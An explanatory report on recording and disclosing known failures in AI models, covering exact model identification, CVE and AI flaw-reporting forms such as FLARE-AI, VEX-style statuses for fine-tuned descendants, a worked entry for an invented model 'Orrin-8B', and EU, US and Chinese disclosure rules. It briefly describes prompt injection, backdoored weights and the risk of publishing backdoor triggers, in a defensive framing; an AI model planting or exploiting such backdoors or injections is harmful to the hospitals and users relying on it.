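The *prompt template* is the fixed text and markers that software puts around a user's request. It can matter a lot, as it did in Wu and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

A developer can identify an open-weight model with a few details. The publisher normally keeps the weights, tokenizer and template in one repository, so a single commit hash identifies all three unless the developer has replaced one of them. A complete entry takes about a minute to write and could read "Orrin-8B, commit 41d7e02, 16-bit, vLLM 0.11.0, 12 November 2025", where vLLM is the serving program.

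Only the supplier of a hosted model can provide most of the missing details, but customers can save evidence of how the model behaved. A company could store ten answers to each of 25 prompts on the day it tests its product, then collect new answers every week and compare them using the method of Gao and colleagues. At the prices they used, each check would cost less than a dollar. The company should repeat a failed check before acting on it, because if each check has a 1% false-alarm rate, a year of independent weekly checks has a 41% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A confirmed change would narrow the date to within a week and give the company a reason to run its product tests again, though it would not show what the supplier had altered.

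## Can a known failure be described so that others can act on it?

A hospital that has identified its base model as Orrin-8B at commit 41d7e02 still needs a failure entry precise enough to act on. Software engineers have been refining vulnerability entries since the CVE list began in 1999, but they could rely on properties of software that a model's behaviour often lacks.

### What a software entry relies on

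A useful entry for a software vulnerability needs to identify the rule that was broken, list the affected versions, and provide a test that shows the problem and a fix. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Engineers can usually agree that a rule has been broken. For example, they rarely argue about whether strangers should be able to run code on a company's server.

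The other parts appear in the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which sets terms for AI companies that want to issue CVE identifiers for flaws their models find in ordinary software. The companies must supply reproducible evidence, list the affected versions, preferably as ranges of releases, and propose a fix where feasible. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, add that a full entry in the US National Vulnerability Database also has a standard product name, a category of weakness and a severity score. These three elements were added years after the CVE list was created.

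The CVE system is mature, but its records still have gaps. According to the CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025), about 480 organisations issue identifiers, and they published 46,959 records in a year. Over 85% of the organisations supply full severity scores and weakness categories, but they are worse at identifying the software and linking to patches. Participants thought the field for affected products might be the most important, yet people fill it in inconsistently. Free text caused much of the trouble, and it could cause similar problems in a list for models.

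### What a model's behaviour lacks

Cattell and colleagues begin with the lack of a rule for how many mistakes make a fault. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is of little use, but a report that explains an easy way to get any message past the filter is valuable. Someone has to decide which cases between these extremes count as faults.

Cattell and colleagues define a *flaw* as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope, and they want model cards to state both in detail. People who report flaws could then check a model's behaviour against its card, but the publisher writes the card. If the card for Orrin-8B said "not for medical use", its developer could dismiss every complaint from a hospital. They therefore propose widening the scope to cover common uses that the publisher did not foresee, with an independent panel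 to settle disputes.

When a vulnerability is disputed, the CVE Program shows both sides' views in the vulnerability's record and leaves readers to decide. The CVE Board (2025) discussed having a group rule on disputes instead, but some participants preferred the current policy. The current policy seems better for models, because a developer and a hospital can disagree about the same behaviour in different products and both be right.

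Affected versions are also harder to list for models than for ordinary software. An engineer who finds a faulty line of code can check which releases contain it. Nobody can locate a fault in a model's weights this way, so a stated range of affected versions is a guess until someone has tested each one.

Reporters and suppliers can also mislead each other with statistics. A reporter can submit ten bad answers without mentioning 10,000 good ones, and a supplier can reject a valid complaint by insisting that the model's error rate is normal. Once a supplier changes a hosted model, the reporter may be unable to reproduce the problem. Cattell and colleagues note that a fix may mean retraining the model, changing its design or redefining its purpose. Users may wait a long time for any of these, so an entry needs to include a workaround.

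### Whether a model can have a CVE

The CVE Program has been working on rules for AI since at least 2024. That December, a member of the CVE Board (2024) warned that outside organisations might shape the scope of AI entries if the programme did not. By October 2025 the programme's AI working group had a draft playbook on problems such as model files that run code and *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications that use models rather than in the models.

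Keller reports one of the group's early conclusions in *No CVE, no problem?*, a post for the security company Zafran. A prompt injection that only gets past a filter would generally not qualify, but one that exposes personal data could.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest case against assigning CVEs to models. It compares a model to a database that correctly answers a malicious query, where the fault lies with the application that let the query through. NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended task in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users fix it. NVIDIA says the answer to both questions is no in almost all cases.

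This is a good argument against entries such as "attackers can trick this model", which would apply to every model. It is much weaker against recording a fault that one set of weights has and another lacks. No attacker is involved when Orrin-8B misses a "no" at the end of a line. The answer to NVIDIA's first question is therefore probably no, but the answer to the second is clearly yes.

NVIDIA makes an exception for deliberately backdoored weights because they are a distinct object that people can track. A hospital would need the same warning whether Orrin's developer caused the fault by accident or an attacker planted it, but under this exception only the planted fault might receive a CVE.

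Cattell and colleagues count two CVEs (entries in the public list of known software vulnerabilities) for machine-learning systems. One is for an email filter whose model attackers could copy, and the other is for code that a language model could be made to run. When researchers fooled Cylance's malware detector, CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published a note, but the flaw did not get a CVE. MITRE, which maintains the CVE list, also maintains the standard list of weakness categories. As of version 4.20 of that second list, MITRE still found it difficult to separate common attacks on AI from the weaknesses they exploit.

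Ordinary mistakes such as Orrin's will therefore need a list of their own, or at least one with a broader scope than CVE.

### Lists and report forms so far

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) has that broader scope. Anyone can submit a failure in any organisation's system, and AVID sorts it under security, ethics or performance, so a misread dose would fit. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares AVID's form with 11 others. AVID's form has 13 to 19 fields, six of them compulsory. AVID publishes reports but, unlike eight of the others, has no process for passing them on to affected suppliers, so a developer has to check the database for them. The comparison covers the forms' design, not how many people use them. ModelOriented's *Introduction to the database Vulnerabilities and Exposures AI models* describes another database, limited to openly available models.

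Cattell and colleagues' process has had one substantial trial, at the hacker conference DEF CON 32. Participants received a model card that stated the model's intent and scope. They prepared statistically valid reports and could take disputes to an independent panel. On AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* page, Cattell describes the process as mostly untested and says the event tried only some of it.

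FLARE-AI is an attempt to connect these efforts through a single reporting form. The 12 existing forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and a researcher whose discovery affected several companies had to fill in a different one for each. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and built a form that produces a machine-readable report, which the researcher can send to many recipients.

| Field | Compulsory? | Use to someone with a related model |
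|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Yes | Shows whom to ask |
| System | Yes | Identifies the model, if the reporter gives an exact version |
| Type of flaw | Yes | Groups similar reports |
| Description | Yes | Explains the failure in free text |
| Kinds of impact | Yes | Suggests which products are at risk |
| Time | Yes | Helps to date a hosted model |
| Session identifier | No | None, but the supplier can find its logs |
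| Steps to reproduce | No | Allows a test |
| Statistical measures | No | Can hold a failure rate |
| People affected, location and policy broken | No | Helps mainly suppliers and regulators |
| Evidence files | No | Can hold test cases |
| Public disclosure | No | Shows whether attackers may already know |

The two fields that a downstream developer needs most, the steps to reproduce and the failure rate, are optional. The researchers made them optional because reporters said long forms would discourage them.

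The paper's sample report shows how much depends on the reporter. It describes an attack that extracted part of the weights of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, but lists the affected system as "GPT-3.5-Turbo", with no date. A program searching for reports about ada would miss it. It also gives the prevalence as "uncommon", which could mean one request in 20 or one in 20,000.

FLARE-AI can route a report to the developer of any model the reporter names. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests a similar system, in which Meta, for example, would subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3". Neither system reaches the developers of products built on Llama unless they also subscribe. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning, so FLARE-AI would need a model record showing which models were built from which before its reports could warn a hospital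 about Orrin-8B.

CERT/CC has also found, from coordinating disclosures, that people who report a problem in one system usually don't check whether others share it. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads its AI security response work, describes this in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. CERT/CC now accepts FLARE-AI reports, looks for other affected suppliers, and can issue CVE identifiers or its own notes. It also keeps a list of disclosure problems that it first wrote for internet-connected devices. It concluded that many of these were common to new kinds of networked system, and has since labelled the ones that affect AI.

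Neither Longpre and colleagues nor the university says how many reports FLARE-AI has handled. Many AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to had not known that reporting channels existed. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, found that 36% of 264 AI vendors had no reporting channel and that only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-specific risks. Many people complain in public forums instead, as with the 325 user reports that Ma and colleagues collected.

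### What "not affected" would mean for a model

A failure entry warns everyone whose product contains the faulty component, including people whose product isn't affected by the fault. Software suppliers deal with this through the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), a machine-readable statement of a product's status for a particular vulnerability: *affected*, *not affected*, *fixed* or *under investigation*.

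CVE records have only begun to accommodate inherited faults. According to CVE Board minutes, the record format had no fields for a fault inherited from an upstream component or for a VEX-like status. The programme scheduled a pilot for April to July 2026 in which suppliers could add their own information to existing records, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026).

CISA's guidance on VEX lists five reasons why a supplier may declare a product not affected. They carry over to models unevenly.

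| Reason for software | Nearest equivalent for a model |
|---|---|
| The component is not in the product | The lineage record shows a different base model |
| The vulnerable code is not in the component | None, since nobody can point to the faulty weights |
| The product never runs the vulnerable code | The product never receives the inputs that cause the fault |
| An attacker cannot control the vulnerable code | None for an accidental fault, which needs no attacker |
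| The product has built-in protection | A tested safeguard, such as a dose check |

The owner of a fine-tuned model would most like to use the second reason, but only testing can support it. Suppose Fernley Health wants to declare that its radiology classifier, FollowUp-Rad 2.1, did not inherit Orrin-8B's trouble with "no" at the end of a line. Fernley should first run the test on Orrin-8B. If Orrin-8B passes, something is wrong with the test or the settings, and a pass by FollowUp-Rad would not show that it lacks the defect.

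Fernley then needs to test enough cases. If Orrin-8B misreads 22% of such reports, a model with the same fault would have only a 0.7% chance of reading 20 in a row correctly (0.78 to the power of 20). But if fine-tuning had cut the error rate to 3%, the model would have a 54% chance of passing all 20. Twenty correct readings in a row rule out only error rates above about 14%.

Requiring 300 clean results, to rule out a failure rate above 1%, can fail sound models, because they too occasionally misread a report for other reasons. A model that does so once in 200 reports has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 without an error. Fernley should instead run each report twice, with and without the line break, and measure the fault by the difference in error rates.

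The reports should also vary in wording and layout, because fine-tuning might have corrected "no / new lesion" without correcting "no / evidence of fracture". Fernley should include results without the product's safeguards, as with the dose check. To test for a backdoor, the tester has to know the trigger. Without it, a supplier can honestly report no more than "under investigation".

VEX has no status for a fault that persists at a lower rate. A supplier would have to choose "affected" whether the rate was 22% or 3%, so the entry should always include the rate.

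### A complete entry

The entry below describes the invented fault in Orrin-8B. It gives 95% confidence intervals calculated by Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula when failures are rare.

| Field | Entry | Can software use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | F-0147, revised 3 March 2026 | Yes |
| Exact model | Orrin-8B, commit 41d7e02, 16-bit, vLLM 0.11.0, original prompt template, tested 12 November 2025 | Yes |
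| Input conditions | English radiology report in which "no" ends a line and the finding starts the next | Partly |
| Wrong behaviour | Treats the finding as present | No |
| Failure rate | 88 of 400 reports, 22.0% (18.2% to 26.3%) | Yes |
| Same reports without the line break | 2 of 400, 0.5% (0.1% to 1.8%) | Yes |
| Test | 20 short reports with correct answers, randomness off; expect about four errors | Yes |
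| Severity by use | High for letters to patients, medium for choosing who needs a scan, low for counting reports by body part | No |
| Descendants tested | Three, with one more under investigation | Yes |
| Workaround | Replace single line breaks with spaces; 3 of 400 misread afterwards | Partly |
| Fixed version | None | Yes |

The results for descendants need a table of their own, because each has a separate owner and a separate status.

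| Descendant | Made by | Errors with the line break | Errors without it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orrin-8B, 4-bit | Quantization | 71 of 300 | 2 of 300 | Affected |
| FollowUp-Rad 2.1 | Fine-tuning on 18,000 radiology reports | 9 of 300 | 1 of 300 | Affected |
| ClinicNote 1.4 | Long training on hospital notes | 4 of 1,000 | 5 of 1,000 | Not affected |
| BillCode 3 | Adapter | Not tested | Not tested | Under investigation |

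ClinicNote made four errors with the line break, but it counts as "not affected" because it made about as many without it. At 95% confidence, the break adds less than about half a percentage point to its error rate. FollowUp-Rad did much better than Orrin-8B, but it made nine errors with the break and one without, which is still good evidence that some of the fault remains.

A program can match the commit to the hospital's records, follow the lineage links and read each status. It can also run the 20 reports, because they have fixed correct answers. Testing automatically would be harder for a fault such as "writes misleading summaries", because a person or another model would have to grade the results.

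A program can check part of the input conditions by searching old reports for a line that ends in "no", which helps the hospital estimate its own risk. If the hospital processes 1,000 reports a week and 2% have such a line, FollowUp-Rad would misread about 0.6 of them a week, or one every 12 days. Unmodified Orrin-8B would misread four or five a week.

Someone at the hospital must still decide whether an unnecessary scan every 12 days is tolerable, and whether the workaround is safe, since removing line breaks could scramble a report set out in columns. Someone also has to notice when a second reporter describes the same fault in different words. The severity field has a separate rating for each use because a single score would be wrong for most of them.

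### The risks of publishing

A public list of failures can help attackers, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports by default, and it can send full technical details to developers while sending fewer to public databases. Longpre and colleagues also cite research showing that disclosure made software companies release patches much faster. That benefit is smaller for open-weight models, because there may be no patch and the publisher cannot reach everyone who has a copy.

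How much an attacker gains from a published description depends on the fault. Few attackers could use the fact that Orrin-8B mishandles line breaks, but every hospital using the model would want to know. A backdoor trigger is far more dangerous to publish. Publishing only its hash would let owners check suspicious inputs, but it would not protect a short trigger, because an ordinary graphics card can hash every six-letter string in about a second. An entry could instead name the affected commit, advise people to stop using it, and withhold the trigger except from owners who ask and can identify themselves. This would slow down testing of descendants, a delay that seems justified for planted faults but not for most accidental ones.

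A model with no entries may also look safer than it is. Popular models will collect more entries because more people use them, so a buyer who counted entries might pick an obscure model that nobody had examined. Given Piao and colleagues' finding, an empty list may mean that the supplier offered no way to report failures. Records should therefore include the tests run as well as the failures found. A buyer could then distinguish "no known failures, no tests reported" from "no known failures after 12,000 tests of medical text", but would still need to check that the tests resembled the intended use.

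An entry for commit 41d7e02 stays true of that commit after an update, but it may or may not be true of the next one. A new version should therefore start as "under investigation" for every fault of the old one, and a program could run the stored tests on the day of release. For a model with 200 entries of 20 cases each, that is 4,000 requests, which is cheap if software can grade the answers. If a hosted model is updated without notice, there is no release announcement to trigger the tests, so a weekly comparison of its answers with saved ones would have to do it.

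## Would suppliers keep the record, and would users act on it?

An entry like F-0147 helps a hospital only if somebody writes it and keeps it current, and the hospital looks it up. Publishers of open models rarely describe their models' risks, and thousands of software projects refer to models that a security scanner has publicly flagged. Some governments now make model suppliers disclose more, but their rules barely cover known failures.

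### How often publishers describe risks

*Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) measured what publishers on Hugging Face disclose. In June 2024 the platform had 700,072 model repositories. The researchers kept the 456,545 that looked ready to use, for example because the page offered sample code for loading the model. A program then checked whether each model card had anything under evaluation and under risks and limitations, ignoring stock phrases such as "More information needed", which some training tools insert automatically.

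About 15.9% of the models had some form of evaluation, but only 2.2%, roughly 10,000 models, came with any description of risks or limitations. The share was about the same for models trained on medical or financial data as for others, so a hospital can't assume that publishers of medical models take more care.

The 2.2% figure probably understates how often users see risks described, because it counts a model with ten downloads the same as one with ten million. Larger teams and publishers of better-liked models were more likely to describe risks, and some publishers do so in a separate paper that the program would have missed. But Chakraborti and colleagues did not judge how good the descriptions were. A card that warned only of "possible inaccuracies" would have counted, so the share of cards with entries as useful as F-0147 must be much lower than 2.2%.

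The researchers also examined which kinds of publisher disclose risks, using 7,092 models whose size and training data were public. After adjusting for size, popularity and other factors, publishers who reported an evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of describing risks. For example, if publishers described risks for 6% of models without a reported evaluation, they would do so for about 14% of otherwise similar models with one.

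Among 789 models that competed on Hugging Face's leaderboard for language models, those with higher scores were less likely to come with a description of their risks. The odds were 53% lower for each standard deviation increase in score. Companies were also less likely to describe risks. The size of these effects is uncertain, because only about 69 of the models had such a description and the analysis estimated the influence of 24 factors at once.

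### Why publishers leave failures out

Most publishers are volunteers. Individuals uploaded 87.6% of the ready-to-use models, and most had received no code contributions from anyone else. The usual guidelines for model cards divide the work among developers, managers and specialists in social effects, but a volunteer has to do all of it. Participants in a 2022 Hugging Face study found the risks section the longest and hardest part of the card to complete.

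The person who writes an entry also gets little of the benefit. For example, a volunteer might spend five hours describing the decimal-comma fault and save 300 companies two hours of testing each, or 600 hours in total. Chakraborti and colleagues add that developers may fear losing users if they disclose risks. Developers also gain nothing by disclosing risks on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy. This fits the finding about high scorers, although the study can't establish that competition caused the lack of disclosure.

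Commercial suppliers have to consider their legal risk. Friedman and Leiserson point out that if a buyer finds something in a product that differs from its bill of materials, the difference can itself be a breach of contract. This makes the document valuable to buyers, but it also gives suppliers a reason to write as little as the contract allows. A patient's lawyer could also use a list of failures as evidence that the supplier knew about a fault, although the same list could help the supplier show that it had warned its customers. Buyers could ease suppliers' concerns by agreeing in the contract that reporting a newly found failure is not a breach.

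Suppliers can cite trade secrecy more plausibly for withholding the name of a base model than for withholding known faults. Naming the base model may reveal a good deal about how the supplier made the product, and perhaps embarrass the supplier. Disclosing that a model misses the word "no" at the end of a line reveals almost nothing about its training data.

Outsiders can fill part of the gap, since anyone who can run a model can test it and publish the failures they find. Lineage is much harder for them to supply after release, as the 60 hours of searching in the PLIP case showed. A buyer with limited bargaining power would therefore do best to press suppliers for lineage and exact versions.

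### Whether warnings reach developers

Many warnings about unsafe model files already exist. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, by Nguyen, Le and Babar, examines what happened after such warnings were published. The researchers started with a public database from Protect AI, a security company that scans models on Hugging Face. In January 2026 the database listed 16,977 models with known problems. The researchers searched GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, for the models' exact names, followed declared links to fine-tuned descendants, and searched apps hosted on Hugging Face.

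| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned descendants | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models |
| Apps on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

Some of these references are harmless. The most common name, which appeared in 976 places, belonged to a tiny model that Hugging Face made for testing software. The next most common belonged to a working model that classifies text as positive or negative. It appeared in 594 places across 449 repositories and in 82 apps, and it had 24 fine-tuned descendants. Its original file was in the pickle format, and only four of the descendants had moved to safetensors.

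Of the 419 descendants in the table, 43 had flags of their own. These problems are passed on mainly because the developer keeps the old file format. Faults in the weights are inherited through a different process, so the count of 43 does not show how often behavioural faults survive fine-tuning.

To find out how developers used the flagged models, Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out test files. They turned each file into a graph of how the model's name moves through the program, and an algorithm searched the graphs for recurring shapes. The shapes fell into four groups:

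- the program passes the name straight to a function that downloads or loads the model;
- it stores the name in a variable and uses the variable later;
- it sends the name through a function that the developer wrote;
- it loads the model only if some condition holds.

None of the recurring patterns included a check of the model's hash, signature or origin. Even the conditions in the last group tested only practical matters, such as whether a copy was already on the computer. A few careful developers may have written unusual checks, which a search for common patterns would miss.

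The researchers then found 553 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way that would let the flagged problem take effect. Most involved pickle files, and in 261 of those the developer had left out or switched off a safeguard offered by the loading function. That count may overstate the danger because it included calls to PyTorch's loader that did not set its safeguard, which is now on by default. In 48 places, however, the developer had explicitly allowed the model's publisher to run code.

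### What the study can and can't establish

These results are good evidence that a warning on a website doesn't stop a flagged model from appearing in other people's software, but weaker evidence that developers disregard warnings. Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group of similar models without flags, so the warnings may have deterred many developers who don't appear in the figures. Some developers may also have chosen a model before the scanner flagged it, and a model's name in the code doesn't prove that anyone ran it.

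All the flags came from one company's scanner and mostly concern file safety. None of the models in the analysis of loading code had a backdoor flag. If many flags are false alarms, as Qin and colleagues found with Hugging Face's "unsafe" labels, developers may be sensible to ignore them. The study therefore tests whether warnings reach users, but it can't show whether users would act on a list of behavioural failures.

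Users might take behavioural failures more seriously than security warnings about model files. A radiology department can run the 20 test reports in F-0147 and see the mistakes for itself, whereas few developers can judge whether a suspicious function in a pickle file is dangerous. But many behavioural entries would be irrelevant to any particular product, and users who keep receiving irrelevant notices may stop reading them.

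A large part of the problem is probably that warnings don't reach developers. A developer types a model's name into a program, which downloads the model without anyone opening the web page that carries the warning. With ordinary packages, tools such as npm's audit command warn developers while they work. Nguyen and colleagues found that many machine-learning libraries rely on the same few Hugging Face download functions, so they suggest putting warnings there. The function could also look up the commit it is about to download, find F-0147 and print the workaround. Users of hosted models download nothing, so their suppliers would have to send notices some other way.

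### How projects keep track of their models

Someone also has to match a warning about a model to the products that use it, and few projects keep the list of models needed to do this. Yasmin and colleagues chose their 401 projects from those with at least 100 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, and examined the code from February 2024. In 58.9% of the projects, the models' names appeared only in the code. Another 20% named some of their models in a settings file or in the documentation, and the rest named all of them there.

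Developers named the model outside the code in 29.5% of projects that used one model, but named every model there in only 13.5% of projects that used several. The few projects that specified a model's version did so only in the code, so a program that read only the documentation and settings files could not have matched any project to a fault in a particular commit.

Software that reads code could do better, because a call that loads a model usually contains the model's name. But 149 of the projects let people swap one model for another. One image-processing project accepts any of four models as a setting, so its code doesn't show which one a given customer is running. An accurate record for such a product has to come from the running system.

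These are the habits of open-source projects, and companies with paying customers may keep better records. Friedman and Leiserson know of at least two major contractors that claim to keep AI bills of materials internally, possibly because they expect the US government to ask for them.

### What European law requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks, to give information to the developers who build on them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this information must let those developers understand what the model can and cannot do and meet their own legal obligations. The article allows suppliers to protect their trade secrets.

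The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents. Suppliers must state the model's intended tasks, rules of use, release date, licence, architecture and number of parameters. They must also explain how to integrate it into other systems, what inputs and outputs it handles, and what kinds of data it was trained and tested on, including where the data came from. The annex has no item for known failures, the exact version, a hash or the models from which this one was made.

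A supplier could therefore complete every item in Annex XII without mentioning a serious fault. The supplier might still break the law, because the general duty covers the model's limitations and suppliers must keep the information up to date. If Orrin's developer knew about the missed "no" and told nobody, a regulator could reasonably conclude that downstream developers did not have a good understanding of the model. But "limitations" is broad, so a supplier could argue that a general warning about errors was enough.

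The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how suppliers can comply. According to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories commit to keeping documentation current and giving the relevant parts to downstream developers. The code's standard form is more useful than Annex XII for identifying a model, because it has entries for evidence of authenticity, such as a hash or the address of a hosted service, and for the names of any general-purpose models that the supplier modified. The form has no separate entry for known failures, and some of its entries go only to regulators. However, signatories also agree to answer requests for further information that a downstream developer needs to understand the model's limitations, normally within 14 days. A developer could use this to ask for a list of known failures.

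The law has a large gap for open models, which are the ones developers can most easily copy and modify. *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the duty to inform downstream developers doesn't apply to models under a free and open-source licence, unless the Act classes them as posing systemic risk. That class is for the most powerful models, and an eight-billion-parameter model like Orrin-8B would almost certainly fall outside it. Under a free and open-source licence, Orrin-8B's developer would therefore owe Fernley Health no information under Article 53.

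People who modify a model rarely take on a supplier's duties either. According to *General-purpose AI models*, by CMS, another law firm, a modifier becomes the supplier of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Even then, its duties cover only the modification. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. Fernley's fine-tuning on 18,000 radiology reports would use a tiny fraction of the original computing. Cursor's training of Composer 2 would probably exceed the threshold, since a Cursor executive says the company used about three times as much computing as had gone into the base model.

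### When the European duties apply

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change Annex XII or the starting date of the rules for general-purpose models.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for suppliers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for suppliers who breach those duties |
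| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as some biometric systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety laws, such as medical devices |

Developers who think a supplier has withheld information can complain to the European Commission, which described the procedure on 31 July 2026 in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Without such complaints, a regulator is unlikely to notice that a supplier has kept a particular fault from its customers.

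The postponed rules include Article 25, which requires the developer of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information the suppliers will provide. The 2026 amendments made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. A developer could use the agreement to obtain exact versions and known failures, which Annex XII leaves out. If FollowUp-Rad counts as a high-risk medical device, Fernley would need such agreements starting in August 2028. It is less clear how this would work with a publisher who put a model online and has never heard of Fernley.

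### Rules in the United States and China

The United States has no general duty like Article 53, so the government's influence comes largely from what it buys. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to ask suppliers of language models for a model card or similar document, their acceptable use policy, and a way for users to send feedback. A model card can list known failures, but the Hugging Face figures suggest that asking for a card doesn't guarantee it will list them.

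President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Friedman and Leiserson mention it as an example of governments acting to reduce AI risks, but not as a source of any requirement for AI bills of materials.

China has a narrower rule on lineage. Since 2024 its internet regulator has required apps built on a registered generative AI service to display the model's name and registration number, either prominently or on the product's details page. If a similar rule had covered Composer 2, Cursor's customers would probably have learned about Kimi K2.5 at launch. But the registration number identifies a service, and the supplier may change the weights behind it. The rule also doesn't require anyone to list failures.

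### Specification first or inventories first

Friedman and Leiserson compare two ways to get suppliers to keep records. One is a supply-side approach, in which companies, researchers and officials first agree on what an AI bill of materials must contain. Toolmakers can then build software for it, and customers know what to ask for. But busy companies may dismiss the work as an academic exercise and decline to take part. Without a deadline, the group could still be arguing over definitions after AI systems have spread through hospitals and banks.

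The demand-side approach begins with a legal or contractual requirement. Governments could demand AI bills of materials by a fixed date, but if nobody has agreed on the contents, each buyer will ask for something different. A supplier with 50 customers might then have to fill in 50 forms, and its customers would struggle to compare forms from different suppliers. Friedman and Leiserson expect industry to fight a requirement like this.

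A milder version would require suppliers only to keep an internal inventory and answer questions about it. The payment-card industry already requires companies to keep an inventory of their custom software and the outside components in it, without prescribing a format. Suppliers could start doing this immediately, but buyers would have to take their word that the inventory exists and is adequate. Outside certification and laws against false claims would help if the requirement were clear enough.

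If suppliers keep their inventories internal, buyers also have to do most of the work of tracing a fault. Suppose a hospital has AI products from 40 suppliers when F-0147 appears. If it has a bill of materials for each product, its software can search them for commit 41d7e02 in seconds. Otherwise, the hospital has to write to all 40 suppliers and wait for every reply.

Friedman and Leiserson would combine the approaches by having contracts require internal inventories now, while a working group agrees on the contents of a shared format. Their model legislation gives officials 540 days to settle the list of contents and another 180 days to write it into procurement rules, so shared records would become compulsory after about two years. Suppliers' experience with the inventories would help the group choose entries that companies can fill in.

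The plan seems sensible for lineage, because suppliers already have that information and mainly need a reason to share it. It would do less for failures. The proposed contract clause obliges suppliers to assess newly reported problems quickly, but neither the clause nor the proposed list of fields requires them to record failures they find themselves. A buyer could add that requirement to the contract.

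### What happened with software bills of materials

Ordinary software got a head start on AI models in 2021, when the NTIA published its minimum list for SBOMs. Agreement on a short list seems to have helped toolmakers, since they signed up more than 24 commercial and open-source tools for a government showcase in 2024. By June 2026, one company's tracker listed 88 standards and regulations related to SBOMs.

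Use has been slower to develop. In 2023 Xia and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked with SBOMs and surveyed another 65. They found that most third-party software came without an SBOM and that the tools for reading SBOMs were immature. Developers also don't always make repairs when the information is available. Many of the AI applications that Ma and colleagues examined still used vulnerable libraries after a fix was out, even though public databases already listed the flaws and the fixes. The study doesn't show how many of these developers had an SBOM.

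Government demand can also weaken. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a rule that had made software suppliers attest to secure development practices, and let each agency decide whether to ask for SBOMs. A supplier that had kept records to meet the government's rule would have lost part of its reason to continue.

Friedman and Leiserson accept that AI bills of materials would do little for customers' security by themselves, and they want a working group to develop uses for them alongside the format. A buyer can more easily check whether it is ready to use them. A hospital, for example, could pick one commit of a popular base model, ask its staff to list every product that contains it, and time them. If the answer takes three weeks, or if nobody knows whom to ask, collecting more bills of materials will not help until someone is responsible for searching them.
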